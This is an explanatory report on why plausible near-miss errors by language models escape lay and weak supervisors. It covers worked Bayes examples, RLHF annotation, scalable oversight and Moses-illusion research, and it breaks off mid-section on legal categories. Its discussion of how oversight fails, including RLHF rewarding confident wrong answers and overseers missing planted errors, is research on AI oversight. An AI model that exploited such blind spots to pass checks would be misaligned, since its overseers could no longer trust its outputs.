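# Plausible near-miss errors and the limits of non-expert oversight

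## What a near-miss error is and who is meant to catch it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to questions in medicine, law, statistics and most other subjects, and some of those answers are wrong. A near-miss error is a wrong answer that replaces the right concept, category or value with a closely related one, such as a similar statute, a related diagnosis or the wrong one of two similar statistics. Much of the work of catching these errors falls to people without training in the subject, and some falls to smaller models. How often they miss errors and how much damage the missed errors cause are separate questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the other.

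### A worked example

A screening test for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of people with the disease test positive. Its specificity is 91%, meaning that 91% of people without the disease test negative, while the other 9% get a false alarm. One in a hundred people who take the test has the disease. Someone who tests positive asks a language model how likely it is that they are ill and gets the answer 90%.

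The true figure is about 9%. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) work through the same numbers for mammography in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*. The easiest method is the one they teach medical students, which is to count people. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9%, or about 89, also test positive.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
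|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Test negative | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

So 98 people hold a positive result and nine of them are ill. That share is the test's positive predictive value. Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives the same result:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.09}=\frac{0.0090}{0.0981}\approx 9\%$$

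The 90% in the model's answer is a real property of the test, its sensitivity, which is the probability of a positive result given the disease. The patient wanted to know the probability of the disease given a positive result. A reader who has never distinguished the two has no reason to object. The number appears in the question, so rereading the question seems to confirm the answer. A reader who tries the specificity instead finds 91%, which looks like a second confirmation. The answer also gives no hint that prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease, matters, although the low prevalence is why the correct figure is lower. If half of the people taking the test were ill, the predictive value would be 91% and the model's answer would be nearly right.

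Like laypeople, medical students and professionals often confuse the two quantities, according to the background section of *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*.

### Near-miss errors and their relatives

A distant error has little relation to the right answer. It would be a distant error if the model had replied that a positive result means a broken wrist, or if a lawyer's assistant program cited fishing regulations in a lease dispute. Most wrong answers fall between near-miss and distant errors, and researchers can choose how far a wrong answer is from the right one, as they have with legal categories.

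Near-misses take different forms in different fields. Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in only one place. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, study models that lack such a definition. A model may then fall back on the ordinary meaning and give an answer that sounds right. In medical coding, hospitals translate diagnoses into the codes of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The error scheme in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* uses "near miss" for confusion between sibling codes and has separate categories for the wrong chapter and for irrelevant codes.

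*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) defines fabrication and omission in clinical notes that a model writes from a consultation transcript. A fabrication is information with no basis in the transcript, such as a symptom nobody mentioned. An omission is a relevant detail that the note leaves out, such as an allergy. A note with a near-miss error might record a real prescription but give the name of a similar drug.

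The distinction matters because each kind of error has to be checked differently. A reader can often expose a fabricated court case by searching for it and finding nothing, but the same search will find a neighbouring statute cited by mistake, because that statute exists. An omission leaves nothing to search for, so the checker has to know what ought to be there. The categories overlap, however. An invented court case with a realistic name can convince a reader as well as any near-miss, so plausibility does not separate the two. Asgari and colleagues also have a category for negation, where the note denies a clinically relevant fact. For a patient with chest pain, writing "no chest pain" reverses the meaning by adding one word.

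In patient safety, a near miss is an incident that did not reach the patient. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice the mistake before the infusion starts. In this report, "near" refers only to how close an error is to the right answer, so a near-miss error may still reach the patient and do its full damage.

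### Measuring nearness

Distance from the right answer sounds like one quantity, but researchers measure it in several ways.

Nearness of meaning is the most common choice for free text. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two texts by the angle between their lists. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so opposites such as hot and cold, or members of the same category such as cat and dog, can score as high as true synonyms. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) focuses on this problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a starker example, the sentences "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share their topic and nearly all their words. A high score therefore shows that two answers concern the same thing, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree.

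When a field has an official classification, researchers can use positions in it to measure how close an error is to the right answer. The ICD arranges diagnoses as leaves on a branching tree, and the method in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* counts the steps from one leaf to another. By this count, two subtypes of hypertension are much closer together than a circulatory and a respiratory disease. For image recognition, *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures how far up a tree of labels the predicted and true labels first share a branch.

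They call that height the "severity" of the mistake, which is an unfortunate word because a mistake's height doesn't always match its consequences. In their own opening example, a self-driving car that mistakes a lamppost for a tree makes a less serious error than one that mistakes a person for a tree. Yet any classification that divides living things from artefacts puts the person closer to the tree than the lamppost is.

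For doses, dates and probabilities, closeness can also be measured by the numerical gap, and here too the measures can disagree. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes a case in which a nurse prepared 20 mg of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, instead of the prescribed 2.0 mg. The written figures differ only by a decimal point, but the prepared dose was ten times the prescribed one. Colleagues noticed the error the same afternoon, but the patient suffered serious neurological harm and died seven months later.

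The closest match to a diagnosis by wording can also differ from the closest match by classification. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* gives the example of auricular neuralgia, or nerve pain in the ear, which belongs with earache in the ICD. A program that matches descriptions by similarity files it under intercostal neuralgia, nerve pain between the ribs, because the names are more alike. Similarly, the screening answer is about as close in meaning as an error can be, with the same two events in reverse order, but its number is off by a factor of ten. A finding that "closer" errors are harder to catch may hold for one of these measures but not another, so it matters which one a study used.

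### Plausibility, miss rate and harm

None of these distances shows whether anyone will believe the error. Plausibility is how likely a given reader is to take an output as correct, so it can't be measured until the reader is specified. Most patients expect to hear the 90% answer, which a statistician would recognize as a textbook blunder. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) specified the reader when they commissioned errors from experts for *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight. They asked for flaws that could deceive someone with limited training in biology, chemistry or physics, even with time to search the internet.

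The miss rate describes what a checker does. It is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts as correct:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

A checker who sees 40 wrong answers and accepts 12 has a miss rate of 30%. Many papers call this the evaluator's false positive rate, since the "positive" verdict is that the answer is correct. Computing it requires a reference answer that the study treats as right, usually based on experts, tests or law. The miss rate can be much lower than the share of wrong answers that seem plausible, because a reader who finds an answer convincing may still check the working and find the mistake. A checker who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a study also needs to report the share of correct answers the checker rejects.

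Harm severity is how bad the consequences would be if someone acted on the error, usually as rated by domain experts. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They grade the possible consequences on a second scale, from minor injury or inconvenience to multiple deaths. These ratings cover harm that might follow, whereas Runciman and colleagues define "degree of harm" as the harm that did follow from an incident. That is much harder to find out when someone has read a model's answer at home.

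Severity assumes that someone acts on the error, so even an absurd error can be severe. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, recall chatbots that told people to eat rocks. Following that advice would be dangerous, but hardly anyone would do it. The screening error is easier to believe, and its severity depends on what happens next. A patient who believes the 90% figure may suffer considerable distress and pay for unnecessary care, while one whose doctor orders a confirmatory test anyway may lose only a few nights' sleep.

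We need separate evidence to determine whether checkers miss near-miss errors more often than distant ones and whether near-miss errors do more harm.

A check that catches gross errors more readily than subtle ones leaves the subtle ones over-represented among the errors that remain, which gives some reason to worry about near-misses. But Schneier and Sanders give a reason to doubt that they are the main worry. They argue that societies have spent centuries building defences against human mistakes, from copyediting to double-entry bookkeeping, and that the weirdness of AI mistakes strains those defences. Confusing sensitivity with predictive value, by contrast, is a mistake humans make, and a statistics lecturer would look for it first.

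It is hard to judge by intuition how harmful near-miss errors are. A slightly wrong diagnosis may lead to the same treatment as the correct one and do no harm, but a slightly wrong dose may kill the patient.

### The weak supervisors

A weak supervisor is a person or model that judges or labels the output of a more capable model. "Weak" is relative to the model and the task, so a good lawyer is a weak supervisor of a proof in topology.

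Users are the largest group of overseers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the overseer at deployment as often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Many users are lay verifiers, people who check an output without training in its subject. Paid annotators judge outputs for the companies that train models. Reviewers examine finished work, and even specialists can be weak in this role. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which human researchers assess AI-written research much as a funding body assesses the results of a grant, and may meet arguments they cannot follow. Smaller models can do any of this work more cheaply, and researchers also use them as stand-ins for human judges.

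Annotators matter beyond the single answer in front of them because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the basic procedure. Annotators rank alternative outputs by some criterion, and where several people have judged the same output, developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that reflects those rankings. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring outputs. In the common version that *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out, the reward model's scores $r$ are fitted so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

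$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The formula has no term for truth, which enters only through the annotators. Coyne notes that annotators typically need some credentials when their judgements serve as evidence on a factual matter. If most annotators prefer a confident 90% to an odd-looking 9%, 90% gets the higher score. Hiring more annotators helps only if their mistakes are independent. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a supervision signal that can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. Majority rule deals with noise but doesn't correct a misconception that the majority shares.

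Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weak supervisors accurately judge the work of more capable models. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. The first, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training. The second, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The problem was first a shortage of human time and later a shortage of human ability. Near-miss errors are mainly a case of the second problem.

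The methods are meant to replace a judgement the supervisor cannot make with one they can. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in a solution. Other schemes split a hard question into easier parts. In the screening test example, a supervisor who could not say whether 90% is right might well be able to check how many of 1,000 people have the disease, how many of those test positive, and how many healthy people also test positive. Frontier laboratories had no documented use of such protocols in production when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* appeared in October 2026, so the evidence on how well they work comes from experiments.

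## Why errors that resemble the truth can survive checking

People usually catch an error because the answer contradicts something they know. If a program cites fishing regulations in a lease dispute, the citation conflicts with nearly everything a tenant knows about leases. If it cites a related housing statute that doesn't apply, the citation conflicts with only one fact, the kind of tenancy the statute covers, and few tenants know that fact. This is the main reason to expect high miss rates on near-miss errors.

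### Where near-misses come from

Language models learn to produce likely text, and a likely wrong answer tends to be the kind of answer the question calls for. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. In one example, the open model DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to give a date only if it knew it. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and all three were ordinary dates but wrong.

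Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, look inside small open models for the cause of such errors, for instance when a model names the wrong city as someone's birthplace. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a score. The outcome depends on the margin between the right token and its strongest rival:

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

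The model gives the wrong answer when a rival token scores higher than the right one. In a substantial share of these failures, Ruscio and Thompson could still read the right token from the model's intermediate calculations. Common words start with a scoring advantage, so a famous city can outscore an obscure one, but removing that advantage rarely restored the right answer.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tested how often models that answer a question wrongly can still pick out the right answer. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and also asked each one as multiple choice, with the four options in four different orders. A wrong answer to the open-ended question counted as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the four orders. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B,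 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Random guessing would meet the same standard about 5% of the time, so the smallest model recognised the right answer barely more often than chance.

The 52–60% figure does not estimate how many mistakes are near-miss errors as defined earlier, because Rana classifies mistakes by whether the model can recognize the right answer, not by how close the wrong answer is to it. Suppose the person is Argentine. If a model answers "Japan" but later picks Argentina from the list, Rana counts a near miss, although Japan is a distant answer by most measures. Rana counts "Chile" as a gap in knowledge if the model can't pick out Argentina, although Chile borders Argentina.

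It does show that ignorance is often not the problem, and a stronger model provides similar evidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between a right candidate and a distractor, and separately answers a question about the deciding fact for each. For about 61% of its wrong choices, one configuration of Anthropic's Claude had answered both separate questions correctly. A model that has the relevant facts but fails to use them seems more likely to give an answer close to the truth than one far from it, though neither experiment measured how close the wrong answers were.

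### The checker lacks the distinction

Someone who has never heard of positive predictive value can't ask whether the 90% in the screening example is one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports work by Chen and colleagues on models that review answer keys. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones. They argue, more generally, that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name. A near-miss error also involves an omission, because the right concept is missing from the page and the checker has to supply it.

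*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification with planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let an attacker slip commands into a database. A sample of three is too small to show how often reviewers miss such errors.

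Readers can miss an error even when they know the correct fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer without objecting, even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe people's monitoring for errors as superficial, so errors that are "close enough" get through. They think this habit makes sense because everyday speech is full of slips, and stopping at each one would stall the conversation. People become less tolerant as errors get more blatant. Expertise should therefore help readers catch more near-miss errors, but not all of them.

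### The checker believes the same thing

If the checker already holds the model's mistaken belief, the wrong answer looks like confirmation. Reading it more carefully won't help.

Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, had people judge true and false claims about scientific controversies, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's fuel demand. Participants made more errors on false claims that fitted their beliefs, and took longer when they judged such claims correctly.

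*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows the effect with answers from a language model. Its 308 participants answered yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. When the assistant gave only a bare answer, participants agreed with it 78% of the time if it was wrong and 67% if it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and they warn against generalizing from this result. The study illustrates what happens when checkers share a misconception with a model, but it doesn't measure how common that is.

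We need to know whether models tend to make the same mistakes as people. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) studied this in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, using 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each question had four options and responses from at least 50 students, which showed which wrong option students chose most often. They tested Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. When the models chose among lettered options and got the answer wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options.

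The overlap was weaker when the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The models' errors then matched the students' most common mistake 39–44% of the time. People who ask a chatbot an open question don't usually list options, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday use. The probability a model assigned to a wrong option also correlated only modestly with the share of students who chose it, at 0.28–0.37 with lettered options and below 0.2 when the texts were scored separately.

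Larger models made far fewer errors, but the kind of errors changed little. On questions with lettered options, the smallest Qwen model got 1,781 wrong and the largest 435, yet the largest model's errors were slightly more likely to match the wrong option students chose most often. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports that models were also moderately successful at predicting the most common wrong option, though most did no better than chance at predicting the least common one.

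Results from newer models give some reason to doubt that the overlap is a fixed feature. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, gave GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models a physics test that had never been online. They ran each of the 21 questions 30 times per model and compared the answers with those of 267 students. There were 20 cases in which a model answered a question wrongly at least once, and in only seven of them did the model's most common wrong option match the students'. In all seven, the model chose that option in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and the wrong options that models chose most often were not the students' most common ones.

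Most of these failures came from misreading a diagram. On a question about a drone crossing a river, GPT-5.2 was wrong every time, while about 84% of students were right. Those students could check that answer fairly well, at least if they looked at the diagram. But the test relies heavily on hand-drawn diagrams, so it is weaker evidence about errors in plain text, which Liu and colleagues studied.

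In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios in plain text. In one, someone turns on the stove while the soup is on the table. Both people and models often failed to conclude that the soup gets colder. The categories of question that were hard for people were also hard for one small model, Gemma-4-12b (correlation 0.89). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were much more accurate than people (90% and 87%, against 71%), but their responses matched human ones less closely.

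Shared misconceptions therefore seem to cause some missed errors, though less so for some of the more capable models. Training on human approval could make this problem worse by rewarding answers that people already believe. A second model may be no safer as a checker if it learned the same misconception from similar text.

### The rest of the text is correct

A near-miss error usually appears among true statements. For example, a doctor's letter might give the right patient, symptoms and test results but name the wrong drug. A reader who checks a few details finds them correct and assumes the rest are too.

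Supporting text seems to make false statements more persuasive. In *Supportively beneficial or convincingly problematic?*, van Moort and Rapp (2026) asked 82 Dutch speakers to judge ideas about well-known historical topics before and after reading short texts. Reading a false statement led to more wrong judgements only when the preceding sentences supported it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83% and with right answers from 67% to 78%.

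Readers may miss errors that resemble the truth partly because they form an overall interpretation and hold on to it. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* describes an experiment in which many readers missed contradictions within a brief paragraph. It proposes that they believed too strongly in their general reading of the text or in their prior beliefs.

People may also miss more errors when errors are rare, as they are when checking a model that is usually right. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more distorted questions when distortions were more common. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a small, suggestive example from people supervising AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct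 task came in between.

Surrounding text can also expose an error. One wrong explanation in the question-answering experiment stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants did better when explanations contradicted themselves like this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that model overseers did not detect fewer errors when the records of another model's work were longer or even self-congratulatory. They caught at least 99% of planted errors on average at every length, but the evidence against each error was always in view. Correct surrounding text is more dangerous when the evidence against an error is elsewhere.

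### What a check leaves behind

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are distant from the truth and 20 are near-misses. A checker catches 95% of the distant errors and 30% of the near-misses. These rates are invented, but the same calculation works with any others. The checker misses 4 distant errors (80 × 0.05) and 14 near-misses (20 × 0.70), so near-misses rise from 20% of the errors before the check to 78% of those that remain.

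The total harm that remains depends on a third quantity, the harm each surviving error does:

$$H=\sum_i n_i\,(1-d_i)\,h_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of errors of type $i$, $d_i$ is the share the checker detects, and $h_i$ is the average harm per error. If a distant error does one unit of harm and a near-miss does $r$ units, the remaining harm is $H = 4 + 14r$. Near-misses cause most of it only if $14r > 4$, so $r$ must be above about 0.29. If $r = 0.1$, near-misses make up 78% of the surviving errors but cause only about a quarter of the remaining harm.

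The break-even value is very sensitive to the detection rates, as rates measured in two studies show. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model judged wrong answers to 1,929 questions. It changed its answer 75% of the time when the wrong answer was plausible and 99% of the time when it belonged to a different question. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI scores for teaching videos and caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The table applies these rates to the same 80 distant errors and 20 near-misses.

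| Detection rates (distant, near-miss) | Distant errors left | Near-misses left | Near-miss share | Break-even $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (95%, 30%) | 4 | 14 | 78% | 0.29 |
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (99%, 75%) | 0.8 | 5 | 86% | 0.16 |
| *EduPanel* (55%, 29%) | 36 | 14.2 | 28% | 2.5 |

These substitutions are rough, because a changed answer isn't quite the same as a detected error, and a score that is four points off is not distant in the way an irrelevant statute is. Near-misses were still harder to catch in both cases, but the effects on the mix of surviving errors are completely different. Near-misses become concentrated among the survivors when they are missed much more often than distant errors. The language model missed plausible errors 25 times as often as unrelated ones, whereas the experts missed small errors only about 1.6 times as often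 as large ones. At the experts' rates, each near-miss would have to do two and a half times the harm of a distant error before near-misses accounted for most of the total harm.

Detection also has to lead to a correction. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. Its standard assumptions are that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors it flags, so the process removes only 64% of detectable errors. Raising the AI's flagging rate to 100% would not reduce the types of error it cannot detect, which have $d_i = 0$ in the formula. Only another kind of review will reduce those.

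### Whether a small error does small harm

An answer close to the truth often leads to nearly the same action as the correct answer. A chicken roasted at 190 degrees instead of 180 is still good to eat. If consequences vary smoothly around the best choice, harm grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. An action a tenth as far off does about a hundredth of the harm, which is far below any break-even value in the table.

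The counterargument is that many fields have sharp boundaries. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so a few wrong letters can put a patient on a different drug. Reversing a sign turns an expected profit into a loss. An employee and an independent contractor may do the same work, but in many countries only the employee is entitled to the minimum wage. Legal categories exist so that different rules can apply to each, and cases near the line between them are the easiest to confuse.

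Both arguments can be true in the same field, because an error can be close to the truth in wording or meaning and still lead to a very different action. The formula uses the average harm of a near-miss. Suppose that near-misses which cross a boundary do as much harm as a distant error, while the others do none. With the invented detection rates, near-misses would cause most of the remaining harm once about 29% of the surviving near-misses crossed a boundary, so they could be the main problem even if most of them were harmless.

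Average harm has to be calculated over the errors that survive checking, which may differ from the errors the model made. Pharmacists who know that two drug names are easily confused may check for that swap, leaving mostly milder near-misses undetected. Because checking catches some errors and misses others, plausibility and harm can also look related among the errors that remain, even if they were unrelated among all the errors the model made.

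Engineers have a method that keeps these quantities apart. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and gives each one separate scores, typically from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to catch. Teams often multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

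The three scores correspond to $h_i$, $n_i$ and $1-d_i$ in the formula for remaining harm. But they are ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. Multiplying them can therefore mislead, since a rare catastrophe with scores of 9, 2 and 2 gets the same 36 as a frequent nuisance with scores of 2, 9 and 2. The separate scores are more useful here, because a team that has given a confusable drug name a 9 for detectability still has to work out what the wrong drug would do to the patient.

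Theory can't supply the numbers for either calculation: the mix of errors current models make, how far detection falls as errors get closer to the truth, or how often a near-miss crosses a boundary that matters. Some checkers may not even find near-misses harder to catch than other errors. A person who knows no topology may be equally unable to reject a neighbouring theorem and an irrelevant one, in which case the two miss rates would be about the same. The gap might be widest among people who know enough to recognize the subject but not enough to tell its concepts apart.

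## Experiments that vary how close the error is to the truth

The most direct way to test whether people overlook near-miss errors more often than distant ones is to keep the task fixed, vary how far the wrong element is from the right one, and count how many people accept it. Psychologists have done this with single words in trivia questions since 1981. More recent studies apply the same idea to the legal categories an AI assistant suggests and the scores an AI judge gives teaching videos.

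### The Moses illusion

The question about Moses and the Ark comes from Erickson and Mattson, who published three experiments in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises them. In the first, participants answered a series of questions after a warning that some might be distorted and have no answer. Four of the questions named the wrong person or thing. Participants gave the ordinary answer to these ("two", in the case of the Ark) 52% of the time, even though they knew the correct facts. In the second, participants judged statements with the wrong word at the front and still accepted 27% of them as true.

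The third experiment varied how close the wrong name was to the right one by replacing Noah with Moses, Adam, Abraham or Richard Nixon. People overlooked the wrong name more often when it was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, puts acceptance of the closely related names at about a third, while Speckmann and Unkelbach again give 52%. The experiment also used only four questions, which is too few to estimate a percentage precisely.

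Later experimenters wrote more questions. One, used by Hannon and Daneman in 2001, asks which comic strip the black and white dog Snoopy appears in. Distorted versions call him a cat or a mouse. The answer is *Peanuts* in every version, so only a reader who checks the description will object. According to Büttner's table of results, participants responded correctly to 53–56% of the questions with a close substitute, such as the cat, and to 64–68% of those with a more remote one, such as the mouse. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave the same questions to an early version of ChatGPT, which also did slightly better on the remote substitutes but missed more than 80% of both kinds.

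Three Dutch studies in the same table report how often participants accepted a false statement as true, which is the miss rate.

| Study | Close substitute accepted | More remote substitute accepted |
|---|---|---|
| van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) | 29% | 16% |
| van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) | 30% | 17% |
| van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) | about 25% | about 10% |

People missed close errors roughly 1.8 to 2.5 times as often as "remote" ones. This ratio probably understates the gap between near-miss and truly distant errors, because the remote names in the two 1990 studies were still related to the right one, more like Adam than Nixon.

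Similarity in sound matters as well as similarity in meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, by Shafto and MacKay (2000), includes a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. Louis and Neil Armstrong have little in common except a surname. In Büttner's summary, participants responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 77% with a name that sounded similar and 67% with one that was similar in meaning. In a second experiment, they responded correctly to 51% of questions with a name that was similar in both ways. Learned associations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong name. Van Oostendorp and Kok had some participants memorise pairs that linked the wrong names to other words from the sentences, and acceptance rose from 17% to 32% for the more remote names and from 30% to 44% for the close ones.

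The illusion is easy to reproduce. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) commissioned 50 new questions, including one about the artist who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid (it is in Barcelona). They gave each human participant one of these questions, and 64% fell for it. Psychologists call such cases semantic illusions. The term also has a second meaning in AI research. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's wrong answer that disappears when someone rephrases the question.

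### Why the wrong word gets through

Reder and Kusbit (1991) considered several explanations. Readers might skip over the wrong word, fail to recall the right fact, or recall it and compare it with the question too loosely. They might also notice the mistake and politely ignore it.

The results in Büttner's table count against most of these explanations. When participants read a question one word at a time, those who missed the error had spent longer on the wrong word than on other content words, so they had not skipped it. In two further experiments, participants who studied the relevant facts beforehand answered more questions correctly overall, but they still fell for 31% of the distorted questions, compared with 35% for those who had not studied. Failure to recall the fact was therefore not the main problem. If people were noticing errors and ignoring them out of politeness, they should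 have found it easier to take every question literally than to ignore small mistakes. Instead, they were faster and more accurate when told to ignore small mistakes.

That left the loose comparison, which became known as the partial-match account. The reader recalls what they know about the Ark and checks whether the question fits it well enough. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, so most of their features match and the reader moves on to the part that needs an answer. Nixon shares almost nothing with Noah, so the reader looks more closely. Similarly, a cat shares more with a dog than a mouse does. A summary of this research at Carnegie Mellon University attributes the failure to notice the mismatch to the other words in the question, which strongly activate the whole scheme in memory.

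Barton and Sanford (1993) tested whether people notice the same error when the words around it change. They asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the accident was a plane crash, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial fits what people expect after a plane crash, so the error was harder to notice in that version.

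Most lay verifiers are in a worse position than these participants, who generally knew the right fact. But the experiments show that ignorance and indifference do not fully explain why people miss errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people and offered "can't say" as an answer to every question. In the first, 98 students still gave the ordinary answer to 49% of the distorted questions, and they wrongly chose "can't say" for about 11% of the sound ones. Paying people for accuracy in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly. When the researchers excluded questions whose facts a participant turned out not to know, the rate fell from 54% to 52%. Instructions may reduce errors more than payment does. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, participants missed 33% of distorted questions when told to balance speed and accuracy and 18% when told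 to put accuracy first.

People who miss the error may still have some sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had participants answer under time pressure while doing a second mental task, then let them reconsider at leisure. Participants who fell for a distorted question were less confident in their answer than they were on sound questions, even when they had to answer quickly. How strongly they sensed the error tended to depend on how closely related the substituted word was to the correct one. A checker's doubts might therefore help identify some of the errors the checker accepts, although this is also hard with the closest substitutes.

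### Experts in their own field

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested how far expertise protects against the illusion. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields and watched for errors, so each student was an expert on some questions and an outsider on the others. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were in fact prospecting for gold.

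The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. The same students worked on both sets of questions, so general carefulness cannot easily explain the difference. They still missed some errors in the field they had studied for years, even when the researchers had printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them.

Directing a reader's attention to the right place does help, though. Brédart and Modolo (1988) found that people accepted 9% of false statements when the sentence emphasised the incorrect word, compared with 34% when it emphasised another word. But emphasis can also make people more likely to object to any statement, true or false. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) attributed at least part of the benefit of printing words in capitals to this shift. A tool that highlights doubtful words could therefore reduce misses partly by increasing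 false alarms, and it would first have to identify which words to highlight.

### Legal categories at three distances

Overlooking Moses has no consequences, and the reader usually knows the right name. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) examined a situation closer to everyday oversight of AI, in which laypeople take advice on a subject they have not studied. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to give reasons for their reports. On Facebook's form for Germany, they must pick from more than twenty options, nearly all of them provisions of the criminal code.

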